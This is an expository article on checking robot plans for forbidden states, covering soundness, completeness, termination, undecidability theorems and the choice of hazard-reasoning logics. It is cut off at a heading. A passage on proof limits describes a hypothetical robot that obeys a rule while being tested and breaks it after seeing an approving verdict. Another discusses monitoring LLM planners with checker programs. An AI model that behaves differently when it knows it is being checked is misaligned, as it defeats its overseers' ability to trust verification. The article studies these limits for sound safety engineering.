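# Bounded safety checks for robot plans: verifying that forbidden states are avoided when the reasoning may not terminate

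## What a plan safety check does, and the three properties wanted of it

A plan safety check is a computation that a robot's software runs before the robot moves. The program that performs it, called the checker, takes in the plan (the actions the robot intends to carry out), a model of how those actions change the world, and a description of the situations the robot must never enter, such as a collision or a metal pot in a running microwave. It returns a verdict on whether the plan can lead to one of those situations. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines mathematically. The check has to cover every run of the plan that the model allows, not just one run as a test drive does.

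Checking every possible run of a plan can take a long time, and with some models the check may never finish. The robot needs an answer by a deadline, so someone has to decide when to stop the computation and what can be concluded from an unfinished one. Both decisions depend on a precise statement of the question the check must answer.

### The question in formal terms

A *state* is a snapshot of the situation, containing only the details the model keeps. An *action* changes the state, and the *transition model* gives the result. *Problem Formulation*, a page from a planning textbook, writes the result as f(x, u), the state that follows when the robot takes action u in state x. It allows infinitely many states, as long as they can be numbered, which causes considerable difficulty later. Its plans are finite lists of actions. Robots also run plans with branches and loops, such as "patrol until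 someone calls you back", and for those the state must also record how far the robot has got in the plan. If an action can turn out in several ways, the model gives a set of next states instead of one.

Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, define safety through the sequence of states that a plan produces from its starting state. The plan satisfies a safety property if the sequence does. With an uncertain start or uncertain outcomes there are many such sequences. Pool the states from all of them and you have the *reachable set* of the plan π, written Reach(π). Write F for the set of *forbidden states*. The plan is safe exactly when

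Reach(π) ∩ F = ∅

or in words, when no state belongs to both sets.

Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) pose the problem in this form in *Verse*, a framework for verifying scenes with several cars or drones. In one scene, the forbidden states include a box of airspace and every arrangement in which two drones come within a metre of each other. The analysis found that one drone enters the box when it moves down to avoid a collision. A path like this, from a starting state to a forbidden one, is called a *counterexample* in *Property Directed Reachability with Extended Resolution* (2025) and most of the field. It is useful because it gives the planner the steps that lead to the forbidden state.

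Most of what follows needs only a much simpler robot, a delivery cart that patrols a corridor. It starts with 13 units of charge and uses one per lap. Reaching 0 in the corridor is forbidden, because a dead cart blocks the way. The model only has to track the charge. A plan of twelve laps has the reachable set {13, 12, …, 1}, which does not contain 0, so the plan is safe. A plan of thirteen laps is unsafe, and its counterexample is the full sequence of charges from 13 down to 0. "Patrol until someone calls you back" is also unsafe, because the model includes the case where nobody calls.

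*Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* (2020) distinguishes bounded verification, which fixes a maximum number of transitions, from unbounded verification, which does not. That last plan, the open-ended patrol, passes a bounded check of up to twelve laps but fails an unbounded one.

### Soundness, completeness, termination

A checker is *sound* if it never calls a plan safe when the model allows that plan to reach a forbidden state. Suppose the cart's checker examines ten laps of the open-ended patrol, finds no forbidden state and returns "safe", but the cart reaches one on lap thirteen. An unsound checker can cause accidents by certifying dangerous plans as safe.

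A checker is *complete* if it accepts every plan that is safe in the model. Suppose the programmer is unsure of the battery and sets the checker to allow for one or two units of charge per lap. The checker now computes an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every state the cart can reach and some it cannot. Six laps still pass, since they use at most twelve units. A seventh could bring the computed charge down to 0, so the checker rejects every plan of seven to twelve laps, although all of them are safe. These rejections, called *false alarms*, cause no harm to anyone, but they prevent deliveries.

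*Termination* means that the checker stops with an answer after finitely many steps, whatever the input. Suppose the corridor has a charger and the plan is to run ten laps, recharge to 13, and repeat. The charge never falls below 3, so a checker that simulates the plan step by step until the charge reaches 0 will never stop. The real cart will stay at its starting point, waiting for an answer.

In this small world, a checker can have all three properties if it keeps a list of the states it has visited. The recharging plan passes through eleven states and then returns to the first, so there is nothing new to examine and the answer is "safe". This method fails for richer models, and for rich enough ones no checker can have all three properties because the problem is undecidable.

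Any one of the three properties is easy to achieve if you ignore the others. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, points out that a tool can be sound by rejecting every case and complete by accepting every case. Both tools would terminate immediately, but neither would be useful. If a tool must err, Meyer prefers false alarms to missed errors, but warns that people have stopped using program analysis tools that flooded them with irrelevant alarms. A warehouse crew might likewise switch off a checker that refuses half their plans.

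False alarms can also lead designers to damage the model. Shrinah and Eder describe a microwave oven whose model permits starting it with the door open, which leads to an error state. A verifier that searches the entire model, regardless of the goal, returns "start oven" as a counterexample. But a planner with the goal of heating food would never produce that plan, because it doesn't heat the food. It would produce a plan to close the door and then start the oven, which is free of errors. Designers who try to eliminate the spurious counterexample may restrict the model so much that it blocks behaviour the robot needs. Checking one plan at a time avoids this problem because it covers only the actions in that plan.

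### The same two words, the other way round

Some of the literature swaps the meanings that "sound" and "complete" have here. The coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon calls an analysis tool sound if it raises no false alarms and complete if it finds all violations. For Meyer, a sound analysis reports all errors. Smaragdakis (2016) describes the same split between neighbouring communities, where a sound dynamic analysis, which watches a program run, typically warns only of true bugs, while a sound static analysis, which works without running the program, catches all of them. Meyer argues that the words have no fixed meaning until someone decides what counts as a violation, and reversing that decision swaps the two properties.

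Many robot plan checkers contain a *hazard reasoner*, a program that derives dangers from facts and rules. For example, it might derive that a metal pot will spark in a running microwave. In logic, such a reasoner is sound if everything it derives follows from the facts and rules, and complete if it derives everything that follows. The checker approves a plan when the reasoner has derived no hazard, so **the soundness of a "safe" verdict depends on the completeness of the hazard reasoner.** If an incomplete reasoner misses the sparks, it is still sound, because it has derived nothing false. But the checker then approves putting the pot in the microwave, and its "safe" verdict is unsound. If the reasoner derives hazards that do not follow, the checker refuses safe plans.

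In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who built the kitchen-safety system VIRF, insist on a complete reasoner for this reason. Their paper uses "false negative" in two senses. In the discussion of reasoners it means an undetected hazard, but in the results the "false negative rate" of 20.2% is the share of safe, achievable tasks that the system refused. A reader who applied the first sense to the results would wrongly conclude that one hazard in five went undetected. Meyer would instead speak of missed violations and false alarms, which avoids this confusion.

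### Safe, unsafe, unknown

Besides "safe" and "unsafe", a checker needs a third verdict, *unknown*, for cases in which it has established neither safety nor danger. The seven-lap plan is one such case under the assumption of one or two units a lap. The computed set contains 0, so the checker cannot return "safe", but "unsafe" would be wrong because the real reachable set stops at 6. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) states that if an over-approximated set touches the unsafe region, the system may enter it, and safety is not guaranteed.

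The checker may also return "unknown" because it used up its *budget*, the limit on time, memory or inference steps for one check, or because the model lacks a fact. VIRF returns "unknown" when it is missing knowledge about the scene, and then asks the user. Recording the cause is useful because the remedies differ. More computing time may allow a check that ran out of budget to finish, and a tighter approximation may settle the seven-lap plan, but neither will show whether a pot is metal without sensor data on the material.

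With "unknown" as a third verdict, a checker can always stop on time and still be sound, provided that "unknown" never counts as approval. The robot then needs something else to do, usually a fallback, which is a manoeuvre already known to be safe. The checker gives up completeness, and it can give up far too much. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound and very fast, but it never approves or rejects a plan. A useful measure of a checker is therefore how often it reaches a definite verdict on the plans its robot actually produces.

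*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier with a different set of three labels: unsafe, safe but short of the goal, and valid. It doesn't need an "unknown" label because it replays a finite list of actions in a deterministic, fully observed world, which always ends. "Unsafe" is also milder there than it sounds. In the standard benchmarks, it mostly means that an action's precondition fails, as when a plan moves a block that still has another block on top of it.

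### Safe according to what?

Each of these verdicts is about a model. If a loaded cart really uses two units a lap, the twelve-lap plan strands it on lap seven, even though the proof of safety is still correct for the model. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the condition a model must meet for a proof to carry over to the real machine. The model must be *reachset-conformant*, meaning that for all admissible starting states and inputs, its reachable set contains everything the real system can reach. The cautious assumption of one or two units a lap meets that condition for both the loaded and the empty cart, so the refusal that seemed needless earlier is correct for a loaded cart.

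A small change to a model can change the result of a safety check. In the Verse experiments, Li and colleagues verified the safety of a scene with three cars on straight parallel lanes. When they changed one line of the scenario to put the same cars on curved lanes, the analysis found a possible violation.

The safety rules can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for physical machines, describes a benchmark for factory equipment controllers. In that benchmark, the obvious safety rule for a valve would have passed sabotaged programs that never terminate, presumably because a program that hangs never gets as far as breaking the rule. Language models increasingly write the formal descriptions too. In one test cited in the survey, a parser could read 96.1% of the planning problems that GPT-4o, an older model, wrote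 from plain-language descriptions, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning.

A plan safety check also depends on the robot perceiving its state correctly. If a gauge reads 13 when the battery holds 9, any checker that relies on the reading can approve an unsafe plan. Wu and colleagues kept such errors out of their main evaluation by using scene descriptions that people had verified by hand. Their headline result was a hazardous-action rate of 0%, but the better of the two perception systems they compared was 76.3% accurate.

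### Plans from language models

Engineers used to choose the form that robot planning started from, so they could build the checker to fit. Language models now write plans from a spoken or typed request, and they are poor at checking their own work. Xu and colleagues extracted intermediate plans from three fairly small reasoning models as they worked. On average, fewer than 37% of the unsafe drafts led to a revision at the next checkpoint. Completing a task is no evidence of safety either. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a study in which learned robot policies succeeded at tabletop tasks more than 90% of the time but were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes.

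So developers put a separate program between the planner and the motors. *SAGE* (2026) uses a checker with no language model, which blocked 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold, across four language-model planners and 38 tasks. The checker clearly increased successful steps for the planner that wrote its plans directly. The gain was not statistically significant for the more structured planners, which already made fewer such mistakes. Other checkers rely on a second model's judgment. In one system from the survey, a separate decision model reviews the task and each proposed action. On 92 simulated tasks, it cut the harm rate from 11.23% to zero for the GPT-6 Astra planner, but only from 61.23% to 12.68% for the GPT-6 Luna planner. Those are good results, but such a judgment does not prove that a plan avoids the forbidden states.

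A proof is easiest to get when the plan is a plain list of steps, as it was for Xu and colleagues. But by 2023 the system Code as Policies was using a language model to write Python programs for robots, and these could contain feedback loops. A program with a loop may have no last step for the checker to reach.

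## Where a check can run forever, and what the impossibility theorems say

A checker can always finish checking a plain list of actions. It computes the effect of the first action on the starting state, tests whether the result is forbidden, and moves on to the next action. Forty actions take forty rounds. If every action has three possible outcomes, there are up to 3^40 runs, or about twelve billion billion. That is too many to follow in practice, but still finite.

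This works because the list is finite, each effect can be computed in finite time, and each action has finitely many outcomes. If a check runs forever, at least one of these conditions does not hold.

### How a check gets stuck

The trouble can start inside a single state. Suppose a cleaning robot plans to spray disinfectant in its dock, and the rules forbid spraying in any place that connects to the nursery. The hazard reasoner has one fact, that a door leads from the dock to the corridor, and two rules:

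```
connected(X,Y) :- door(X,Y).
connected(X,Y) :- connected(X,Z), door(Z,Y).
```

This is Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and". Prolog tries the rules from top to bottom and the conditions of each rule from left to right. Here is what happens when the checker needs to know whether the dock connects to the nursery:

- **Call 1, connected(dock, nursery).** No door joins the two, so the upper rule fails. The lower rule needs some place Z1 that connects to the dock, which leads to a new call.
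- **Call 2, connected(dock, Z1).** The upper rule finds the corridor. But no door leads from the corridor to the nursery, so Prolog goes back to look for another Z1. The lower rule now needs a place Z2 that connects to the dock.
- **Call 3, connected(dock, Z2).** The upper rule finds the corridor again. No door leads onward from there, so the lower rule needs a place Z3.
- **Call 4, connected(dock, Z3).** This is call 3 with a new variable name, and so is every call after it.

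The search continues until the memory is full, although a floor plan shows that the answer is no. Programmers call such a rule *left-recursive* because its leftmost condition is another call to the rule itself. The question is decidable, and known repairs to the search procedure deal with it. Prolog would have found "yes" in one step if the question had been whether the dock connects to the corridor. Here the answer is "no" and Prolog hangs, which matters because a checker must reach the answer "no hazard" before it can approve a plan.

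Loops in the plan are the more familiar cause. The delivery cart that runs ten laps, recharges and repeats never reaches a last action, but a checker that keeps a list of visited states can stop when it reaches a state already on the list. Adding a lap counter to the model, perhaps to schedule tyre changes, doesn't change how safe the cart is. But the counter goes up forever, so no state ever repeats and the checker can't use the list to stop.

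Continuous motion causes a similar problem. A cart that rolls one metre passes through infinitely many positions, so the checker has to compute with ranges of positions. Say the cart's sideways error starts at zero. On each lap a laser correction halves the error, and then the wheels add up to 1 centimetre. The largest possible error after successive laps is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 centimetres, and so on. It never reaches 2 centimetres, so the cart can't hit the wall, which is 3 centimetres away. But the range of possible errors grows on every lap, so a checker that keeps computing until the range stops growing will run forever.

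The cart's surroundings can also make a check run forever. If people may press its buttons in any order and as often as they like, there is no longest sequence of presses, so a checker that works through the sequences one by one can go on without finishing.

Computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, shows that no checker can settle every robot program, even though a person can settle all of these examples in a minute or two.

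### From the halting problem to the forbidden state

The proof starts from the *halting problem*, which is to decide, given a program B and an input y, whether B eventually stops on y. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm gets this right in every case. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose an algorithm A always answered correctly. Then a programmer could build a new program, A′, which takes any program B and uses A to find out whether B stops when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, A′ goes into an endless loop, and if it is no, A′ stops. When A′ is given its own text, it cannot stop, because A would then answer yes and A′ would loop. It cannot loop either, because A would then answer no and A′ would stop. This is a contradiction, so A cannot exist.

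To carry this over to robots, one needs a robot program that does harm exactly when some other program halts. van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, construct one. Applied to the delivery cart, it works like this:

1. Take any program B and input y.
2. Write a cart program R that stores B and y and patrols a corridor that has a charger.
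3. In every control cycle, R makes its normal patrol move and also simulates the next hundred steps of B on y, saving the intermediate result.
4. If the simulation ever reaches the point where B stops, R drives the cart into the stairwell, which is forbidden.
5. R therefore enters a forbidden state exactly if B stops on y.
6. Suppose a checker always stopped with the right answer for every robot program. Give it R. The verdict "unsafe" would mean that B stops on y, and "safe" would mean that it doesn't. The checker would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

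Writing R is mechanical and doesn't require knowing in advance whether B stops. Every control cycle of R finishes on time, so R would pass a test for frozen software. But the construction needs unlimited memory, because the saved state of B can keep growing.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting result in 1953. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states his theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Let each program have a number x, and let φₓ be the function that program x computes, which may be undefined on inputs where the program never stops. If some of these functions have a property P and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether φₓ has P. The theorem covers what a program computes, not features of its text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can easily decide.

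Strictly, Rice's theorem does not apply to the cart. It concerns the function a program computes, and two programs can compute the same function even if only one of them drives the cart through the stairwell. To cover forbidden states, we need the six-step argument above or a version of Rice's theorem made for robots.

### Danger can be confirmed, safety may not be

No checker can always decide whether a program is safe, but a simple one can find every unsafe program in a model with definite outcomes. It simulates the program step by step and stops when it meets a forbidden state. If the cart enters the stairwell at step 4,000,000, the checker eventually reaches that step and returns the counterexample. If the program is safe, the simulation never ends. A procedure that is sure to stop for only one of the two answers is called a *semidecision procedure*. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues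 present two in *Hybrid Automata* for models that mix software with continuous motion, where safety is undecidable even under tight restrictions.

No procedure can confirm every safe program in finite time. If one could, running it alongside the simulator would decide whether any given program is safe, because one of the two would always stop. That question is undecidable, so for any sound checker there are safe programs it will never approve, however much time it gets.

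To prove safety over unlimited time, a checker usually needs an invariant. For the recharging cart, "the charge is at least 3" is always true, but it doesn't work as a proof because a lap that starts at 3 would end at 2. The checker can instead use the condition that charge plus laps since the last recharge equals 13, with at most ten such laps. This condition holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies that the charge is at least 3.

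Finding such a condition can be arbitrarily hard. Suppose the program B inside the cart searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. The cart is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so proving the cart safe would prove the conjecture. A checker that simulates the cart for an hour and finds nothing has only shown that each even number B tested in that hour is the sum of two primes.

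### Results about robots

Englert and colleagues built their paper around a railway switch. An engineer with a bad record delivers new control software for it, along with the source code. A guard robot must detain her until it has established whether the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. If the software is good, the robot must release her and let her install it. If it is malicious, she stays in custody. In the hardest version, she also promises that, for some fixed number c, the software finishes within c·n + c steps on every input of n symbols. This rules out infinite loops but does not remove the problem.

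Even when every run of the switch software is short, a robot can't always tell whether the software can throw the switch. Given a program B and an input y as before, we can write switch software that simulates n steps of B on y when its own input has n symbols. If B stops within those n steps, the software throws the switch, and otherwise it ends without throwing it. Some input throws the switch exactly if B stops on y, so a robot that could always tell whether such software can throw the switch could also solve the halting problem. The difficulty here comes entirely from the infinite number of possible inputs.

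van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call this "a somewhat special problem", since the right decision depends on solving the halting problem for somebody else's program. Englert and colleagues themselves allow that such cases may be rare and artificial. The story also gives the robot only two choices, and that does a lot of the work. A railway that treats "unknown" as a reason to keep the old switch and send the engineer home avoids both the crash and the endless detention. It may lose some good software that way.

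van Leeuwen and Wiedermann wanted a result that did not depend on such a story. Their 2021 theorem covers any rule that some robot program always obeys and an altered version of that program sometimes breaks. No algorithm can tell, for every robot with unlimited memory, whether it always obeys the rule. For robots with bounded memory they study a narrower task, judging the instructions that one robot sends to another. They conclude that no deterministic module can do this for all robots within feasible limits. The module has to answer yes or no, and they explicitly rule out "I don't know".

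A year later, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved a version of Rice's theorem for robots in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. They describe a robot by the endless streams of sensor readings and responses it can produce. They show that no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether it has a given property if three conditions hold. Some robots must have the property and others lack it. The robots must be able to run any computation, or hand it to a cloud service that can. The property must also be *regular*, which means roughly that a violation stays a violation whatever came before it. "Never drive into the stairwell" is regular, but "deliver at least one parcel" is not, because a robot that idles forever violates it only if it hasn't already delivered one.

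They also considered a verifier that reads the program and then tests the robot for any length of time. Their proof uses a robot that can see the verifier's verdict. The robot obeys the rule during the test, then breaks it if the verdict is "yes, it complies" and keeps obeying it if the verdict is "no", so the verdict is wrong either way. The argument requires that the robot can see the verdict and that the verifier must answer yes or no, but it doesn't require a robot that can run any computation.

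For continuous motion, whether a check is guaranteed to finish depends on the model. A *hybrid automaton* is a model with a finite number of modes, such as "driving" and "parked", and quantities that change continuously within each mode. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows that an algorithm can always decide whether such a model reaches a given state if each quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits and the model obeys two restrictions. It must never compare quantities that have different rate limits, and it must give a quantity a new value whenever its rate limits change. The paper illustrates such rates with a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. A real tank breaks the second restriction, because its water level doesn't jump when the valve turns.

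Without either restriction the question becomes undecidable, even for a model with ordinary clocks and just one *stopwatch*, a clock that can pause. Even an ordinary cart has a stopwatch if it records how long its motor has run and stops counting when it parks. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2018) proves that limiting the total time makes the question decidable again for stopwatch models.

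Whole numbers can cause undecidability even without continuous motion. Helmert showed in 2002 that planning becomes undecidable when actions can change numbers, even if they only add constants and their preconditions only compare numbers with zero. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) explain in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* that this is because such actions can imitate an *abacus program*, which can only add 1 to a register, subtract 1, and jump to another line if a register is zero. For example, the instruction "line 3: add 1 to register A and go to line 5" becomes an action that requires the line number to be 3, adds 1 to A and sets the line number to 5. If the goal is to reach the program's last line, a plan exists exactly when the program halts. Two registers are enough to imitate any computer program.

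If we replace the goal with a forbidden state, Helmert's result implies that no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether some sequence of actions reaches that state. Checking one finite plan is much easier because it doesn't require considering everything the robot could do.

### A checker that may answer "don't know"

Several of these theorems depend on the checker having to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, study systems that may always say "don't know" instead. They call a system *accurate* if every answer it does give is correct, so an accurate plan checker is right whenever it says "safe" or "unsafe". A system is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. They may assume this because of a proof or years of good experience, and they may be wrong.

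The planning theorem concerns problems with a start state, a goal state and moves whose effects a program computes. Every deterministic system that is accurate and trusted outputs "don't know" on at least one problem that has no solution, although a person can prove in a few lines that no solution exists.

The proof uses another program that does the opposite of what the system predicts. Call the system A, and let the program D run A on the question of whether D halts. D halts if A outputs "does not halt" and loops forever otherwise. An accurate A can give neither answer, because D would make either one false. So A abstains, D loops forever, and anyone who trusts A to be accurate can conclude from this reasoning that D never halts. This becomes a planning problem if each configuration of D is a state, each step is a move, and halting is the goal, which no sequence of moves reaches. If halting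 is the forbidden state instead, D is safe, but A can never verify it.

A can't follow the same reasoning. The proof assumes that A is accurate, and a person can use that assumption to conclude that D does not halt. If A did the same and output "does not halt", D would halt and the assumption would be false. An improved system A′ could handle D, but a new program built around A′ would defeat it in turn. Panigrahy and Sharan do not take this as evidence that people reason better than machines in general. The human proof also establishes nothing if A is inaccurate.

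The limits also apply to finite problems. For any number T, there is a graph of size T and a question about whether one point in it can be reached from another, which the system must answer with "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. Yet a person who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that the point is unreachable. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for harmful states, provided that the system always finishes and does not enter harmful states itself.

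This is less alarming for a robot builder than it sounds, because D calls the checker that examines it, and a patrol plan normally doesn't. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They add that such calls may not be far-fetched for general-purpose systems, which is a fair point, since a language model that writes robot programs could easily produce "take the lift if the checker approves, otherwise take the stairs". A designer can forbid plans to call the checker, which prevents the easiest way of creating such cases, though a plan with enough memory could carry its own copy.

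### Does it follow that robot safety cannot be verified?

Gumbau Mezquita draws this conclusion, arguing that AI cannot, even in principle, be both truly general and verifiably safe. In 2021 a paper with a similar argument about superintelligent AI attracted a lot of press attention. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objected that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

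The theorems rule out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program in a class, but they don't show that any particular robot cannot be proved safe. The recharging cart belongs to a class for which no general checker exists, yet two lines of arithmetic prove it safe. A builder also doesn't have to accept every program in the class. The cart that waits for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is unverifiable for most practical purposes, so the sensible response is not to build it.

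Restricting the design can make planning decidable again. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that planning with two numeric variables and no others is decidable, and gave a search procedure that always stops. Adding one true-or-false variable makes the problem undecidable. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* adds further decidable cases. A designer can also choose a logic in which every question gets an answer.

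Wiedermann and van Leeuwen overstate their results when they write that these rule out "ethical governors", programs that watch a robot and stop it from acting unethically. The results do rule out a governor that must classify every robot correctly. But a governor that blocks whatever it cannot verify only has to be sound, and no theorem here rules that out, though such a governor will raise false alarms.

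Real robots also have finite memory, so in principle a checker can examine every state and stop. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which is finite and therefore decidable, but has far too many positions for anyone to search. For finite machines the limit is time, and for a robot with a deadline, a check that takes too long may be no more useful than one that never ends.

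### Machines that always halt

One response to programs that run forever is to build only programs that halt. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI in general. Developers would build each system from a finite set of operations proved to behave as intended, and every system would have to reach a final state after finitely many steps. Safety would then come from the architecture, so nobody would have to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary program.

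The halting requirement helps when the input is fixed, because a checker can then run the program to its end. It is not enough for checking safety over all inputs. The railway software of Englert and colleagues halts quickly on every input, but its safety is still undecidable, so a builder would also have to limit the length of the inputs. The requirement is also awkward for a patrol robot, whose job has no natural end. A builder could require only that each control cycle halts, but van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's theorem covers robots that meet that condition.

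Allowing only programs that are guaranteed to halt limits what a machine can compute. Suppose a systematic method generates a list of programs that take a number and always halt with a number as output. A new program can take a number n, run the nth program on the list with input n, and add 1 to the result. This program always halts, but it differs from every program on the list. Any such method therefore leaves out some programs that always halt, though few robots would need them.

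Gumbau Mezquita objects that the proposal only moves the difficulty. Checking one fixed finite system is decidable but can take an impractical amount of computation, and checking a property across all possible finite systems is undecidable again. The amount of computation matters to any robot builder. Undecidability matters mainly for systems that rewrite themselves and could become any of those finite systems, because a company that sells one model of cart needs a proof only for that model.

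Building from proven operations is the stronger part of the proposal, but the proofs have to hold when the operations are combined. Putting a metal pot in a microwave is safe while the oven is off, and starting the oven is safe while it is empty. A robot that puts the pot in and then starts the oven causes sparks. The proof for "start the oven" has to include the condition that there is no metal inside, and something has to check that condition whenever the robot combines the two actions.

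## Choosing a logic in which every question gets an answer

Whether it is safe to start an oven depends on what is inside, and a hazard reasoner has to work out the answer from facts and rules. If the rules are written in Prolog, the reasoner may run forever. More restricted languages leave out the features that make endless reasoning possible, so every query is decidable. The designer then has to check whether the restricted language can still describe the hazards.

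### Six languages for describing hazards

The smallest useful language is a finite-state planning model. It has a fixed list of objects and of facts that are each true or false, such as "pot 1 is in microwave 1". Twenty such facts give about a million states, and a designer can forbid any combination of them. Many planners read such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Stepping through one list of actions is quick, but telling whether *any* list of actions could reach a forbidden state is harder. That amounts to finding a plan, which *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) describes as PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class need only moderate memory, but all known methods can take exponential time.

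Writing separate facts for forty pots is tedious, and Datalog avoids it with variables:

```
metal(X)  :- pot(X).
unsafe(M) :- microwave(M), on(M), contains(M,X), metal(X).
```

Datalog looks like Prolog, but its rules can never create new objects. With 50 objects, "contains" can hold for at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. A reasoner that keeps adding facts must eventually run out of new ones and stop, even on the left-recursive rules that made Prolog hang. For a fixed set of rules, the running time grows polynomially with the number of facts.

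The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is a standard for writing *ontologies*, formal vocabularies with definitions. Its reduced version, OWL 2 EL, can define a hazard as "a microwave that is on and contains something metal". It can also state that every kettle has a heating element, which implies that the element exists even if nobody has listed it. Reasoning in OWL 2 EL takes polynomial time, and the reasoner ELK can classify SNOMED CT, an enormous medical vocabulary, in seconds. But OWL 2 EL has no "or", no "only" and hardly any counting.

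The much larger OWL 2 DL has all three. If a camera can tell that a pan is steel or aluminium but not which, an OWL 2 DL reasoner can consider both cases and conclude that the pan is metal. Counting allows rules such as "the robot can carry at most five objects", an example from *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies (Extended Version)* (John and Koopmann, 2024). Every query still ends, but the worst case is very slow. It falls in the class N2EXPTIME, whose time limits grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion steps, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion.

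Even OWL 2 DL has trouble with conditions that go round in a circle. Suppose a robot is about to pour liquid x into container y, y already contains z, and x reacts with z. OWL can cover one pair of chemicals at a time, such as ammonia and bleach. The Semantic Web Rule Language, SWRL, adds if-then rules to OWL and can cover all pairs at once:

```
pours(a,x), into(a,y), contains(y,z), reactsWith(x,z)  →  Hazard(a)
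```

OWL with unrestricted SWRL rules is undecidable. The usual fix, which *SWRL2SPIN* (2018) credits to Motik and colleagues, is to allow only *DL-safe* rules, which *A Novel Approach to Multimedia Ontology Engineering for Automated Reasoning* (2016) describes as SWRL rules restricted to known individuals. Every query then terminates. *The Semantic Web Rule Language Expressiveness Extensions* (2019) adds that the inferences remain sound but may be incomplete. This is a problem for a hazard reasoner, because missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. If the ontology implies that every mop bucket contains some bleach solution, but nobody has named the solution in this bucket, the pouring rule won't fire, so designers who use DL-safe rules should name every object that could matter.

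Prolog can build lists and other structures of any size, so it can express any hazard that a program can compute, such as the total load on a shelf, but a query may never end.

| Language | Hazards it can express | Do queries always end? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state planning model | Combinations of listed facts about listed objects | Yes | One pass for a fixed list of actions; PSPACE-complete for "can any plan get there?" |
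| Datalog | General rules about listed objects | Yes | Polynomial in the facts; exponential if the rules grow too |
| OWL 2 EL | Definitions using "and" and "some", including implied objects | Yes | Polynomial |
| OWL 2 DL | The same with "or", "not", "only" and counting | Yes | N2EXPTIME-complete |
| OWL with SWRL | Also circular conditions across several objects | No; yes with DL-safe rules | No limit without the restriction |
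| Prolog | Anything a program can compute | No | No limit |

### What a missing fact means

Suppose the robot's description of a kitchen includes a bowl but not its material. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything the description leaves out is false, so the bowl is not metal. Under the *open-world assumption*, the material is unknown, so the bowl may be metal. PDDL, Datalog and Prolog assume a closed world, and OWL assumes an open one.

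Wu and colleagues consider the open-world assumption essential for a robot with imperfect sensors. If a sensor fails to report that a container holds flammable liquid, a Prolog program concludes that it doesn't. This danger is real, but it also depends on how the designer phrases the rule. In a closed world, "Do not start the microwave if it contains metal" lets the bowl through, while "Start the microwave only if everything inside is on the list of microwave-safe objects" stops it. With the second phrasing, gaps in the description lead the robot to refuse the plan rather than carry out an unsafe one.

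Eiter and colleagues designed a planning language, K, in which a fact can be true, false or unknown. It has two kinds of negation. "-metal(bowl)" means that the robot knows the bowl is not metal, and "not metal(bowl)" means only that it doesn't know the bowl to be metal. A kitchen designer could combine the two:

```
nonexecutable start(M) if inside(X,M), not -metal(X).
```

This blocks the microwave whenever it holds something the robot does not know to be free of metal. With a fixed list of objects, the model remains finite, so the reasoning still terminates on every question. However, finding a plan that works however the unknown facts turn out is NEXPTIME-complete, which is probably harder than ordinary planning.

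Designers can also add open-world knowledge to a closed-world planner. In *Automated Planning with Ontologies under Coherence Update Semantics*, Borgwardt, Nhu and Röger (2025) let the planner check whether certain conditions follow from an ontology. They translate the result into PDDL, and the size of the translation grows only polynomially. *Expressivity of Planning with Horn Description Logic Ontologies (Technical Report)* (2022) shows that such translations also exist for some richer ontology languages, but probably not for Horn-SROIQ. So PDDL's closed-world assumption is a weaker reason to reject PDDL than Wu and colleagues suggest.

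The brackets don't remove the danger of missing facts, however. In an example by Borgwardt and colleagues, a robot may move a block if the ontology does *not* imply that another block is on top, so a missing inference counts as permission.

### A kitchen checker built on OWL 2 DL

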